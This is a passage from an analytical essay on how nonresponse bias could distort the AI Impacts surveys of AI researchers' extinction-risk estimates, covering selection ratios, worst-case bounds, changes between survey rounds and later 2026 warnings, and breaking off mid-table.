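Zhang and colleagues compared their respondents with 446 people who had not replied. Doctoral students made up 33% of respondents and 20% of nonrespondents. The average h-index was 14 among respondents and 20 among nonrespondents. (An h-index of 14 means having 14 papers that have each been cited at least 14 times.) Academics were also more common among respondents (80% against 68%), but the share working in industry was almost the same (35% and 36%). People can work in both. The team saw no "concerning levels of response bias".

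In both the 2019 and 2023 checks, highly cited researchers replied less often. It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the extinction figures, because in 2023 highly cited respondents were slightly more concerned than average, while respondents who had been in the field longest were slightly less concerned.

Zhang's team also wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 of them (24%) answered. The views of those who did not reply are on record from the 2016 survey, which is rare for nonrespondents.

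The team scored each person's answer to the five-outcome question by multiplying each outcome's probability by a value from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad" and adding the results. The average score in 2016 was 0.52 for all respondents and 0.48 for the 68 who answered the question again in 2019. The difference is small on a four-point scale and smaller than the returning group's standard error of 0.09. The 2016 forecast dates were also similar. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 2058 for all respondents and in 2062 for the 49 returning respondents whose forecasts the team could match.

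People's outlook in 2016 therefore seems to have had little to do with whether they replied in 2019. This is better evidence than any comparison of job titles, but the group is small, and everyone in it had answered this kind of survey at least once. Researchers who would never answer one might be different.

In the 2019 survey, the median probability for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2% and the mean was 7%, compared with 5% and 9% in the 2016 ESPAI. Both surveys sampled authors from the same two conferences and had similar response rates, so it isn't obvious that nonresponse explains the gap.

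Most of the 2019 respondents also answered questions about a less powerful kind of machine than ESPAI describes. Zhang's team defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, while ESPAI's definition covers every task. The 2019 respondents who got ESPAI's definition were slightly less optimistic, but the difference could have been due to chance.

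Missing answers to individual questions may also have affected the results. Only 373 people, at most about 70% of participants, answered the question about outcomes. This was partly because a technical error left questions out of some questionnaires, and the team had to send a corrected version in March 2020.

AI Impacts fairly notes that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own because the wording changed. The 2019 median of 2% is still relevant to the claim that researchers have given 5% in every survey. The median fell by more than half, while the mean fell by only two points.

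### Reasons for taking part or refusing

Grace expects people who work on AI safety to be more likely to answer. Some of them know about the survey in advance, and a handful wrote to check that colleagues with an interest in safety had received an invitation. To estimate how many such respondents there could be, she uses a question about how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal". The median on the extinction questions would still be 5% if AI Impacts left out everyone who had given the subject at least moderate thought.

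This is a strong reply to the worry that enthusiasts produced the 5%, but it does not address the possibility that people who think the risk is negligible stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions, is one known example. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link that let people explain why they were declining. Of the tens of thousands of people invited, 12 used it. Two of them gave reasons related to their opinions, among others. They did not want the survey to help campaigns to slow AI down, or to draw attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

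Grace estimates from this that opinions might explain about 10% of refusals, though she thinks the true share is probably lower. Two out of twelve is consistent with a true share of about 2% to 48%, and people who explain why they refused a survey may have stronger feelings than those who delete the email. The more ordinary reasons are also hard to interpret. Grace points out that someone who says they have no time might have found 15 minutes if they were more worried about AI.

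## How far could the missing answers move the result?

The handful of people who explained why they declined can't show how much nonresponse moved the extinction figures, but arithmetic can show how much it could have. The bias in a mean depends on how many people are missing and how different their answers would have been:

bias = (share who did not respond) × (mean of respondents − mean of nonrespondents)

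In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond. The respondents' mean on the general version was 16.2%. If the nonrespondents would have averaged 10%, the mean for everyone contacted would be 10.9%, and the bias would be 5.3 points (0.85 × (16.2 − 10)). If they would also have averaged 16.2%, there would be no bias despite the low response rate.

The same formula can be written in terms of each person's probability of responding:

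bias = (covariance between probability of responding and answer) / (average probability of responding)

The covariance measures whether people who would give higher answers are also more likely to respond. *Against All Odds*, a paper on falling response rates, uses this version of the formula to explain that a low response rate causes no bias if the covariance is zero. If the covariance isn't zero, a lower response rate increases the bias, because the formula divides the covariance by the response rate.

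### Assuming nothing about the missing people

The most cautious approach is to let the nonrespondents hold any views at all. The economist Charles Manski is known for this kind of calculation, whose results are called worst-case bounds. On the loss-of-control version, 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The lowest possible share for everyone contacted assumes that every nonrespondent would have answered below 10%, and the highest assumes that every one would have answered 10% or more:

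- Lowest: 0.15 × 51.4% ≈ 8%
- Highest: 0.15 × 51.4% + 85% ≈ 93%

In the general version, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, but the share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 7% to 92%. The range is always 85 points wide because 85% of the answers are missing. The mean for the general version could be anywhere from 2% to 87%.

Nonrespondents outnumber respondents by more than five to one, so the missing answers could put the median anywhere from 0% to 100%. Worst-case bounds can narrow that range only when more than half of the population has responded, and no round of ESPAI has had a response rate close to 50%.

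On the five-outcome question, 57.8% of the 2,704 people who answered gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. That is about 1,560 published AI researchers, of whom about 1,020 gave it at least 10%. Even if every nonrespondent thought the risk was zero, the 1,560 would be one in twelve of those contacted, so nobody can use nonresponse to defend the claim that people who work in AI don't worry about catastrophe.

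Any stronger conclusion, such as "most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk", needs an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

### If concerned researchers were likelier to respond

Paul Christiano suggested a simple way to state that assumption in an exchange with lilly, who had criticized ESPAI's response rate. He asked lilly to estimate the size of the suspected bias. For example, he said, if 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and researchers concerned about the risk were three times as likely to respond as those who weren't, the true share might be only 20%.

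The number three in his example is the selection ratio. To correct a percentage for it, convert the percentage to odds and divide by the ratio:

true odds = observed odds / selection ratio

A share of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing the odds by three gives 0.22, or a share of 18%, slightly below Christiano's round figure. The table shows the same correction for two of the 2023 results.

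| Selection ratio | At least 5% on "extremely bad" | At least 10% on the general version | Lowest percentile of respondents where the true median could fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 57.8% | 47% | 50th |
| 1.37 | 50% | 39% | 42nd |
| 1.5 | 48% | 37% | 40th |
| 2 | 41% | 31% | 33rd |
| 3 | 31% | 23% | 25th |
| 5 | 22% | 15% | 17th |

If concerned researchers were 1.37 times as likely to respond as the others, correcting for the difference would lower the 57.8% to 50%. That ratio corresponds to response rates of about 17.4% and 12.7%, a gap of less than five points. The 10% median for loss of control is more sensitive to nonresponse. A ratio of 1.06, or response rates of about 15.5% and 14.6%, would take it below 10%.

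The last column follows from the same reasoning. If nobody was more than three times as likely to respond as anybody else, the true median can't be lower than the respondents' 25th percentile. It would equal that percentile if everyone above it was three times as likely to respond as everyone below it.

The interquartile ranges that Grace and colleagues published put the 25th percentile at about 1% for the general and loss-of-control versions of the question and about 0.1% for the 100-year version. A selection ratio of three could therefore cut the median on the general version from 5% to 1%.

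The mean would fall less. If people who answered 10% or more on the general version were three times as likely to respond as those who answered less, and the lower group averaged between 1% and 4%, the mean would drop from 16.2% to between 8% and 10%.

If unconcerned researchers were instead three times as likely to respond as concerned ones, the median could be as high as 20%. Christiano thought a ratio of about 1.5 in either direction was a sensible starting point, so an observed 40% might really be 30% or 50%. That range includes 1.37, so on his assumptions the claim that most researchers see at least a 5% risk could be false, although the median would still be between 1% and 5%.

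### Why 2,778 answers may be worth 70

The size of the 2023 survey does nothing to reduce this problem. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) showed how little a large sample can be worth when people select themselves into it. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data*, he splits the error of a sample average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answered, σ is the standard deviation of opinions, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's opinion and whether they answered. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero and shrinks as the population grows, but in a survey that people choose to take, it need not do either.

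Suppose ρ is 0.05 in the 2023 survey, which most researchers would call a negligible correlation. The middle factor is √(15,681/2,778) = 2.38, and σ is about 0.5 for a share near one half, so the error is 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.5, or about 6 points. A random sample with a typical error that large would contain

n / ((N − n) × ρ²) = 2,778 / (15,681 × 0.0025) ≈ 70 people.

A random sample of 2,778 people would have a typical error of about 1 percentage point. In Meng's example, about 2.3 million survey responses before the 2016 US presidential election were only as accurate as a random sample of 400 for estimating Donald Trump's support, because responding and supporting Trump had a correlation of about 0.005 in size. The same correlation would cause less error in ESPAI because 15% of its population responded, compared with 1% in Meng's example.

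The correlation and the selection ratio are two ways to describe the same bias. For a share near one half, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.3. The ratio of 1.37 that would erase the majority corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07. Christiano's ratio of three corresponds to about 0.24, which would make the whole survey about as accurate as a random sample of three answers.

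### What survey research predicts

Researchers use leverage-salience theory, which Robert Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning proposed in 2000, to explain when nonresponse causes bias. The theory holds that people care about different features of a survey, such as its topic, its sponsor or the payment. A feature's leverage is how much it matters to someone, and its salience is how prominent the invitation makes it. Bias arises when the invitation emphasizes a feature that matters to people and is related to their answers.

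ESPAI's invitation emphasized payment and "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Under the theory, it would have attracted many respondents who like thinking about the future of AI, and some who wanted $50. Worried researchers would be overrepresented only if people interested in AI's future also tend to be more worried.

A biased sample can give accurate results on one question and inaccurate results on another. According to the Pew Research Center, telephone polls greatly overstate how active Americans are in their communities, because active people are also more likely to answer surveys. But these people have much the same political opinions as everyone else, so the polls are much more accurate on politics.

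This is also why a response rate is a poor guide to bias. In 2008, Groves and Emilia Peytcheva combined 59 studies that had some independent information about nonrespondents and found only a weak link between a survey's response rate and its bias. Much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey. *Against All Odds* notes that a later analysis of 69 papers, by Cornesse and Bosnjak in 2018, found more bias at lower response rates. The two findings are compatible because response rates can matter on average and still be a poor guide to the bias on a particular question. A 15% response rate is a reason to look for bias on the extinction questions, but it is very little help in estimating the size of that bias.

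### People who opened the survey and left

The 492 people who opened the 2023 questionnaire and answered nothing are the only nonrespondents known to have seen any of it. They could see at most three pages of questions before reaching one they had to answer, and only the third mentions extinction. AI Impacts concludes that the bias from people leaving at this stage must be small.

The majority could disappear, though. If all 492 people who left would have put less than 5% on "extremely bad", the share at 5% or more would fall from 57.8% to 49%. The selection ratio among people who opened the questionnaire would then be 1.43, the highest this stage could produce. They very probably didn't all leave because they thought the risk was low, since some people close any survey when they see how long it is. If a third of them did, the share would be about 54%.

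### Did interest in the subject make people more worried?

If people who think a lot about advanced AI were more willing to respond, the effect on the results depends on how much their answers differ from other people's. On the extinction questions the difference was modest, with a median of 9% among those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little about them.

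Two appendix tables on the five-outcome question contradict each other. The first shows that 71% of people who had thought a lot put more than 10% on "extremely bad", compared with 34% of people who had thought little. The next gives both groups a median of 5%. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%, so at least one table is wrong. Grace and colleagues included both tables in the preprint and kept them in the journal version.

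The total for the whole survey shows that the table with the 71% is wrong. Across all 2,704 respondents, 37.8%, or about 1,022 people, put at least 10% on "extremely bad". If the 71% were right, the two groups would account for about 1,001 of them, and almost nobody in between could have answered 10% or more.

| Thought given to the subject | People | At least 10% on "extremely bad", as printed | If two figures are swapped |
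|---|---|---|---|
| Very little or a little | 621 | 34% | 34% |
| Everyone else (by subtraction) | 970 | 2% | 37% |
| A lot or a great deal | 1,113 | 71% | 41% |

The printed figures for people who had thought a lot are 41% for "extremely good" and 71% for "extremely bad". Swapping them makes the "extremely bad" share rise smoothly from 34% to 41%. It also removes the conflict with the medians, provided that "greater than 10%" in the table means "at least 10%". A swap is the most likely explanation, although only the raw data can confirm it.

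The mistake matters because the printed figures would make interest in the subject a serious source of bias. Suppose people who had thought a lot about the subject were three times as likely to respond as others. Correcting for this would cut the share of respondents answering 10% or more from 37.8% to 25% with the printed 71%, but only to 36.6% with 41%. The mistake also weakens Grace's argument from the same data that examples of rare events would not lower researchers' answers much. People who had thought more did give higher probabilities, but the difference was much smaller than in the printed table.

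The 5% median among respondents who had thought little about the subject is still good evidence that enthusiasts alone did not produce the figure. But that group would also be missing anyone who dismissed the subject as silly without much thought and ignored the invitation.

### Knowing the arguments and being worried

A smaller survey links worry to knowledge of AI safety, the study of how to prevent advanced AI from causing harm. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. The respondents rated how well they knew several terms from the field, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

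People who knew that term better were less likely to agree that others overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are worried, and they alone could produce some of the correlation between familiarity and worry. Field also acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

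Even taken at face value, the 0.23 correlation between familiarity with these ideas and opinion implies only a limited bias in ESPAI. If familiarity were the only link between opinion and responding, the correlation between those two would be roughly 0.23 times the correlation between familiarity and responding. Suppose the latter were 0.2, which would require the more familiar half of researchers to be almost three times as likely to respond as the other half. The product would still be only about 0.05, the value in the example where 2,778 answers were about as accurate as a random sample of 70.

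That is an error of 5 or 6 points in a share near one half. It would put the share giving at least 5% just above half and lower the loss-of-control median to below 10%, but it is much smaller than the effect of a selection ratio of three.

### An audience that chose the subject

A March 2026 survey at Harvard University shows how people answer when they all know the subject and have come because of it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned people at a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, interviewed him on stage and put counterarguments to him.

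About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. Their question began with the wording of ESPAI's general version. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was about 50%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the AI researchers. After the talk, their median was in the 60–80% range.

Self-selection is an obvious reason for the gap, but Kestin and Soares list several others. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which removes one way for things to go well. Most of the audience were not AI researchers. The event took place more than two years after the ESPAI round, and AI had advanced a great deal in between.

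The answer format may also have mattered. People chose from seven ranges, five of them above 20%. The lowest was "under 5%", so someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose the same range as someone who thought it was 4%. If people lean towards spreading their answers evenly across survey categories, a list like this would tend to raise the answers.

If selection explains the whole gap, though, people who put the probability at 40% or more would have to be about four times as likely to attend the talk as others. Before the talk, 57% of the audience gave estimates that high. At most a quarter of ESPAI respondents went above 20% on the general version, so at most a quarter can have given 40% or more. If the true share was smaller, the difference in attendance would have to be larger.

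So a ratio of three is possible when an event has "Everyone Dies" in its title, but much less likely with an email that offers $50 and doesn't mention risk.

### How large is the ratio likely to be?

Christiano gave a similar reason for doubting a ratio of two or three. The largest ratios between demographic groups' response rates were around 1.5, even for traits that plausibly affect how busy people are. He would be surprised if views about extinction mattered more than that, since the invitation didn't mention the subject. He added that a ratio of two would create what statisticians call a "piranha problem", because it is hard for one outcome to have many large, independent influences. If opinions about extinction doubled the response rate, opinions on many other subjects presumably would too.

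Lilly replied that a response rate below about 70% generally raises concerns about bias, and that at 15% "you really cannot rule this out". Lilly also suspected bias because a computer science professor, who was sympathetic to worries about AI risk, had reported that the results did not match what colleagues said. Katja Grace asked why impressions like that should be less biased than a survey.

The professor's impression has some value because it covers people who ignore surveys. But conversation among colleagues is closer to the UCL survey's open question than to ESPAI's request for a probability, and someone who would answer 5% if asked may never bring up extinction unprompted.

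The most direct evidence comes from people who took the 2016 survey and were invited again in 2019. Those who responded again had been about as optimistic in 2016 as the whole group. This suggests a ratio near one, though everyone invited had already been willing to take such a survey once.

A ratio between 1 and 1.5 fits this evidence best, and 2 seems a reasonable upper limit. At 2, about 31% of researchers would still put the risk at 10% or more on the general version of the question, and the median would be between 1% and 5%. The claim that a large minority of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk therefore holds under any bias that looks plausible. The claim that most see at least a 5% risk may not, because a ratio of 1.37 would be enough to make it false, and that is well within the plausible range.

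### Asking some of them again

AI Impacts could replace much of this guesswork by following up a random sample of nonrespondents. Instead of sending a fifth reminder to 15,000 people, it could try harder to reach 500 of them, by offering more money, phoning, or meeting them at conferences. A very short questionnaire would help, and the five-outcome question alone takes about a minute.

If 300 of the 500 people in the follow-up answered, they would represent 60% of all nonrespondents, and the share of the original population unaccounted for would fall from 85% to 34%. If 40% of the 300 gave a probability of at least 10% on the loss-of-control version, the worst-case bounds would narrow from 8% and 93% to about 28% and 62%, apart from sampling error. The median would also have bounds for the first time, because more than half of the population would be covered. Bounding the median would require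 a response rate of at least 41% in the follow-up, about the rate one team achieved by approaching researchers at conferences.

Larger payments are affordable. Paying 300 people $300 each would cost $90,000, and AI Impacts says it spent roughly $100,000 on payments to respondents. It also mentions paying some people much more than $50 as a way to estimate nonresponse bias. This would work best if the larger offers were assigned at random. If the better-paid group responded at a much higher rate and gave the same answers, the selection ratio would probably be close to one.

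Answers from 300 nonrespondents would be enough to test the majority claim, which fails if fewer than 48.6% of nonrespondents would put at least 5% on "extremely bad". Among respondents the share was 57.8%, about nine points higher, and the standard error with 300 people is about three points. If nonrespondents think like respondents, the follow-up would very probably find a share above 48.6%.

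## What changed after ChatGPT?

A selection ratio between 1 and 1.5 applies to one survey at one time. Two surveys are harder to compare because the ratio may have changed between them, along with researchers' opinions.

AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey from June 12 to August 3, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ran the next one in October 2023. In between, other companies released rival chatbots, governments started drafting rules for AI, and two widely signed letters made AI risk a public controversy. One letter called for a pause in training the largest AI systems, and the other compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Although the two questionnaires were nearly the same, the events of that year may not explain every difference in the answers.

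| Measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Year with a 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| "Extremely bad", median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad", mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| General extinction question, mean | not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |
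| Loss-of-control question, mean | not asked | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Want AI safety research to have higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

### The dates moved a long way

The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Over those first six years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, roughly as it would if the forecast date had stayed the same. It then fell from 37 years to 24 in little more than one year.

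Chance is a poor explanation for the change between rounds. Grace and colleagues compared the rounds with Yuen's test, which sets aside the most extreme answers before comparing averages, and found p = .0001 for HLMI and p = .0052 for FAOL among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format. The change was also larger than the effect of answer format. The fixed-years format draws later dates, but in 2023 it gave a wait of 34 years for HLMI, less than the 37 years that both formats together had given in 2022.

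The 48-year change in the FAOL date deserves less weight. That forecast had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, and the 2022 figure comes from only 202 people. Because the FAOL curve rises slowly, even a small change in the estimated probabilities also moves the date by many years.

Forecasts for nearer, more concrete milestones moved much less. The 50% dates for the 32 tasks included in both rounds came forward by one year on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. This is partly because a task expected within eight years can't move 13 years closer. Some individual dates still moved a lot. For example, according to AI Impacts, the date for automating AI researchers' jobs moved a quarter of a century closer.

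### Most answers about risk did not

The medians for both extinction questions stayed the same, and the means hardly moved. The average change in the means, weighted toward the more precise estimate, was −0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5. The 2022 samples were small, so a real rise or fall of up to about three points could have gone undetected.

The five-outcome question gave a different result. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the standard error of the change in that share is

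√(0.48 × 0.52 / 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 2,704) ≈ 2.3 percentage points,

so a ten-point fall is more than four standard errors. The lost probability went mostly to "mostly good" and "roughly neutral", which each gained about three points.

The 2022 answers look like the outlier. The mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 9% in both 2016 and 2023, so the fall after 2022 does not continue an earlier trend. AI Impacts had reported that the share of respondents giving "extremely bad" at least 50% tripled from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. In 2023, only one in ten gave it even 25%.

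### Changed minds or different people?

One possible cause of the fall is that the survey expanded from two venues to six. For this to explain the whole fall, respondents from the four new venues would have had to average about 2% on "extremely bad" while NeurIPS and ICML authors stayed at 14%. But Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two conferences, who made up 58% of the 2023 respondents, had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

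The mix of respondents may also have changed, as the public letters may have made either worried researchers or sceptics more willing to respond. If worried researchers had been 1.5 times as likely as others to respond in 2022, but only equally likely in 2023, the share giving "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10% would have fallen from 48% to 38% without anyone changing their mind.

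A survey that draws a new sample each time, which statisticians call a repeated cross-section, can't rule this out. The observed odds in each round are the true odds multiplied by the selection ratio, so

change in observed odds = change in selection ratio × change in true odds.

The observed odds fell to 0.66 of their earlier value. The true odds may have fallen by that much because opinions changed, or the selection ratio may have, or each may have fallen to about 0.81 of its earlier value. A larger sample wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because the observed odds give only the product of the true odds and the selection ratio.

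A panel survey, which questions the same people again, can separate changes of mind from changes in who responds. If AI Impacts had recontacted all 738 respondents from 2022 and 24% had answered, the same rate as when Zhang's team recontacted the 2016 group, it would have had about 176 people. If individual changes varied about as much as the answers themselves, with a standard deviation of 23 points, the standard error of the average change would be 1.7 points, small enough to detect a five-point fall. Comparing the panel's change with the change between the full samples would then show how much of the latter came from different people answering. Panels lose members, though, and those who leave may be the ones whose views changed most.

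Even without a panel, the extinction questions offer some evidence. If researchers had become less worried in general, or if less worried researchers had responded, the same respondents should have given lower answers to the extinction questions too. A five-point fall in those answers would be more than three standard errors from what the surveys found.

Something specific to the five-outcome question is therefore a more likely explanation. The 2023 questionnaire added questions about risks, and half of the respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios before they reached the five outcomes. For that list to explain the whole fall, people who saw it would have had to average 4% while the others stayed at 14%. One page of questions is unlikely to have such a large effect, so the list probably explains at most part of the fall. Researchers may also have become less worried about HLMI but stayed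 as worried about AI in general, though the steady loss-of-control answers make that less likely.

A change in researchers' views explains the shorter timelines in the 2023 survey better than a change in who responded. If the letters had drawn in many worried people with shorter timelines, estimates of extinction risk should also have risen, and they did not. The survey could still have attracted people who were excited about AI and not worried by it.

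### Why earlier dates did not bring more worry

Many people who worry about AI argue that faster progress leaves less time to make it safe. On that view, the risk should be higher if the forecast date moves 13 years closer.

Expecting HLMI sooner need not change a respondent's answers to most of these questions, however. In the five-outcome question, respondents must assume that HLMI will exist, and the general extinction question has no deadline. Someone who thinks that HLMI is certain to arrive eventually, and that it carries a 5% risk whenever it does, should give the same answer after moving its date from 2060 to 2047. Only the 100-year version depends directly on timing, and AI Impacts did not ask it in 2022.

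Respondents also disagreed about whether faster progress is dangerous. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% preferred a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current speed. If these preferences reflect beliefs about safety, earlier forecasts for advanced AI would raise some people's risk estimates and lower others', with little effect on the average.

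Views about what follows HLMI were also stable. In both rounds, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Respondents seem to have changed their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive but not their other views.

Another explanation is that respondents are expressing an attitude toward extinction risk as a number. Someone who considers the risk "small but serious" can write 5% in any year, even if their AI timeline has changed. The median for "extremely bad" is weak evidence for this, since it was 5% in all three rounds while the mean rose and fell by five points.

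### A mathematical problem solved 24 years early

The date forecasts can be checked against events. In 2023 respondents estimated when AI could solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, by about 2050. The forecast for proving theorems good enough for a top journal was 22 years.

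In November 2026, three years after the survey, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. Whether this strictly meets the milestone depends on how much people contributed. Other results suggest that the need for human input was no longer much of an obstacle. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites manuscripts that OpenAI published on October 6. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026), OpenAI's model had tackled about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each.

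An early result doesn't refute a probability forecast, because the forecast allowed for it. If the chance of success had been the same every year, a forecast of 50% after 27 years would imply

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%

within three years. If respondents expected progress to start slowly, their forecast for 2026 was lower still. Events with a 7% chance happen all the time, and nobody can tell from one of them whether the forecast should have been 7% or 50%.

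The result is still evidence against the forecast. Someone who had given a 50% chance of success by the end of 2026 assigned the outcome about seven times the probability that the forecast did, so a reader who had trusted both equally should now trust that person about seven times as much on this question. The result also counts against the order in which respondents expected milestones to arrive, since they had expected a machine-written bestselling novel around 2030, about 20 years before the mathematics.

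Judging whether a group's forecasts are generally too late requires checking many of them. ESPAI's 39 tasks would help, but they are not 39 independent tests, because one advance in general-purpose AI can bring many of them forward together. Choosing which forecasts to check after news breaks also biases the score. A solved Millennium Prize problem makes headlines, but a robot's continued inability to wire a new house, which respondents expected robots to be able to do after 17 years, does not. A fairer method would be to choose a date now, such as the end of 2028, and score every task then.

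The 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so its failure to arrive by then is only weak evidence against the forecast.

The mathematics result is weak evidence for or against the 5% figure. It suggests that capable machines may arrive earlier than researchers predicted, but the researchers' answers about extinction depend mostly on what they think such machines would do.

### The 2024 round and the warnings of 2026

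AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024, but the journal paper of October 2025 covers only 2022 and 2023, and researchers still use the 2023 answers as a benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question with those of 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' figure of 10% is twice the researchers' median. Language models learn from text written by people, probably including many articles that quote the survey, so their figure isn't independent evidence.

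People inside the industry have become more outspoken. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories warn that AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it, but the statement does not mention extinction.

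The September warnings were blunter. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). According to Common Dreams, Coxon said many colleagues privately fear that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Paul Christiano, who had argued in the debate over ESPAI that nonresponse bias was probably modest, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

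Others gave numbers. Klainerman lists several:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment: more than 10% within the next decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI: about 50%, with no stated deadline.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI: reportedly 70% within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These figures can't be averaged or compared with ESPAI's because they have different deadlines and conditions and come from people who chose to speak out.

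A month of headlines about extinction could affect the next survey even if it changes nobody's considered opinion. The invitation's vague description, "the future of AI progress", protected the 2023 round from nonresponse bias only as long as the phrase didn't make people think of extinction. More researchers will now guess what the survey asks, and those with strong views either way have a new reason to answer or refuse.

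The warnings also made people familiar with a particular estimate, 10%, which Hubinger and Nanda both gave. On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents in 2023 already answered 10% or more. If four more in every hundred answered 10% because they had just read that number, the median would double from 5% to 10%, and newspapers could report that AI researchers now see twice the risk.

Differences in question wording make such changes hard to interpret. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 7, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The nearest ESPAI figure is the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, but ESPAI asked what pace would make respondents optimistic and did not offer "stop" as an option.

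If the true share were still 35%, and people who wanted to slow down were 1.5 times as likely to respond (a selection ratio of 1.5), the survey would find about 45%. Getting past 50% would take a ratio of almost 1.9, near the upper limit of what seems plausible for ESPAI, though a survey announced amid the September headlines might well have a higher ratio than ESPAI did. The result therefore probably reflects some real change of opinion, different wording, or both, but the size of any change in opinion is uncertain without the sample, the response rate and the exact question.

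AI Impacts is well placed to measure the change because it surveyed a large group before the warnings. It could start by asking the 2,778 people who answered in 2023 the same questions in the same order. If 24% replied, about 660 people would have answered twice, enough to detect a shift of about two points in the mean. This would work best if the team can still match each person to their earlier answers.

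## Do the answers put limits on the probability itself?

Wording, answer format and nonresponse all affect how well ESPAI measures what AI researchers believe, but most people who quote the 5% want to know how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If all 18,459 people AI Impacts contacted had answered carefully, it would know exactly what they thought, but they could all be wrong.

Here, the probability of extinction means the number that the best available evidence supports, whether or not anybody has worked it out. It can't be a frequency, like the share of babies who are girls, because humanity's future happens only once.

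### Sets of probabilities

Sometimes the evidence doesn't support a single probability. The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red ball is 1/3, but the probability of drawing a black one could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Some decision theorists would keep that whole range of probabilities instead of picking one number from it. Others would give black a probability of 1/3 too, because nothing favours black over yellow.

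People who want a set of probabilities for AI often turn to experts. The simplest method treats each expert's answer as a candidate and accepts everything between the lowest and the highest. If n experts answer p₁ to pₙ, the set is

[min(p₁, …, pₙ), max(p₁, …, pₙ)].

Cautious decision rules such as maxmin depend on the lowest and highest probabilities in the set. The 60 balls of unknown colour determine these limits for the urn, but taking them from the experts' answers assumes that the right probability lies somewhere within the range of those answers.

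### Three ranges from the same survey

The 2023 answers give at least three ranges, depending on what one takes the ends to be.

| Range | Limits | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of respondents, general version | about 1% to 20% | How much researchers disagree |
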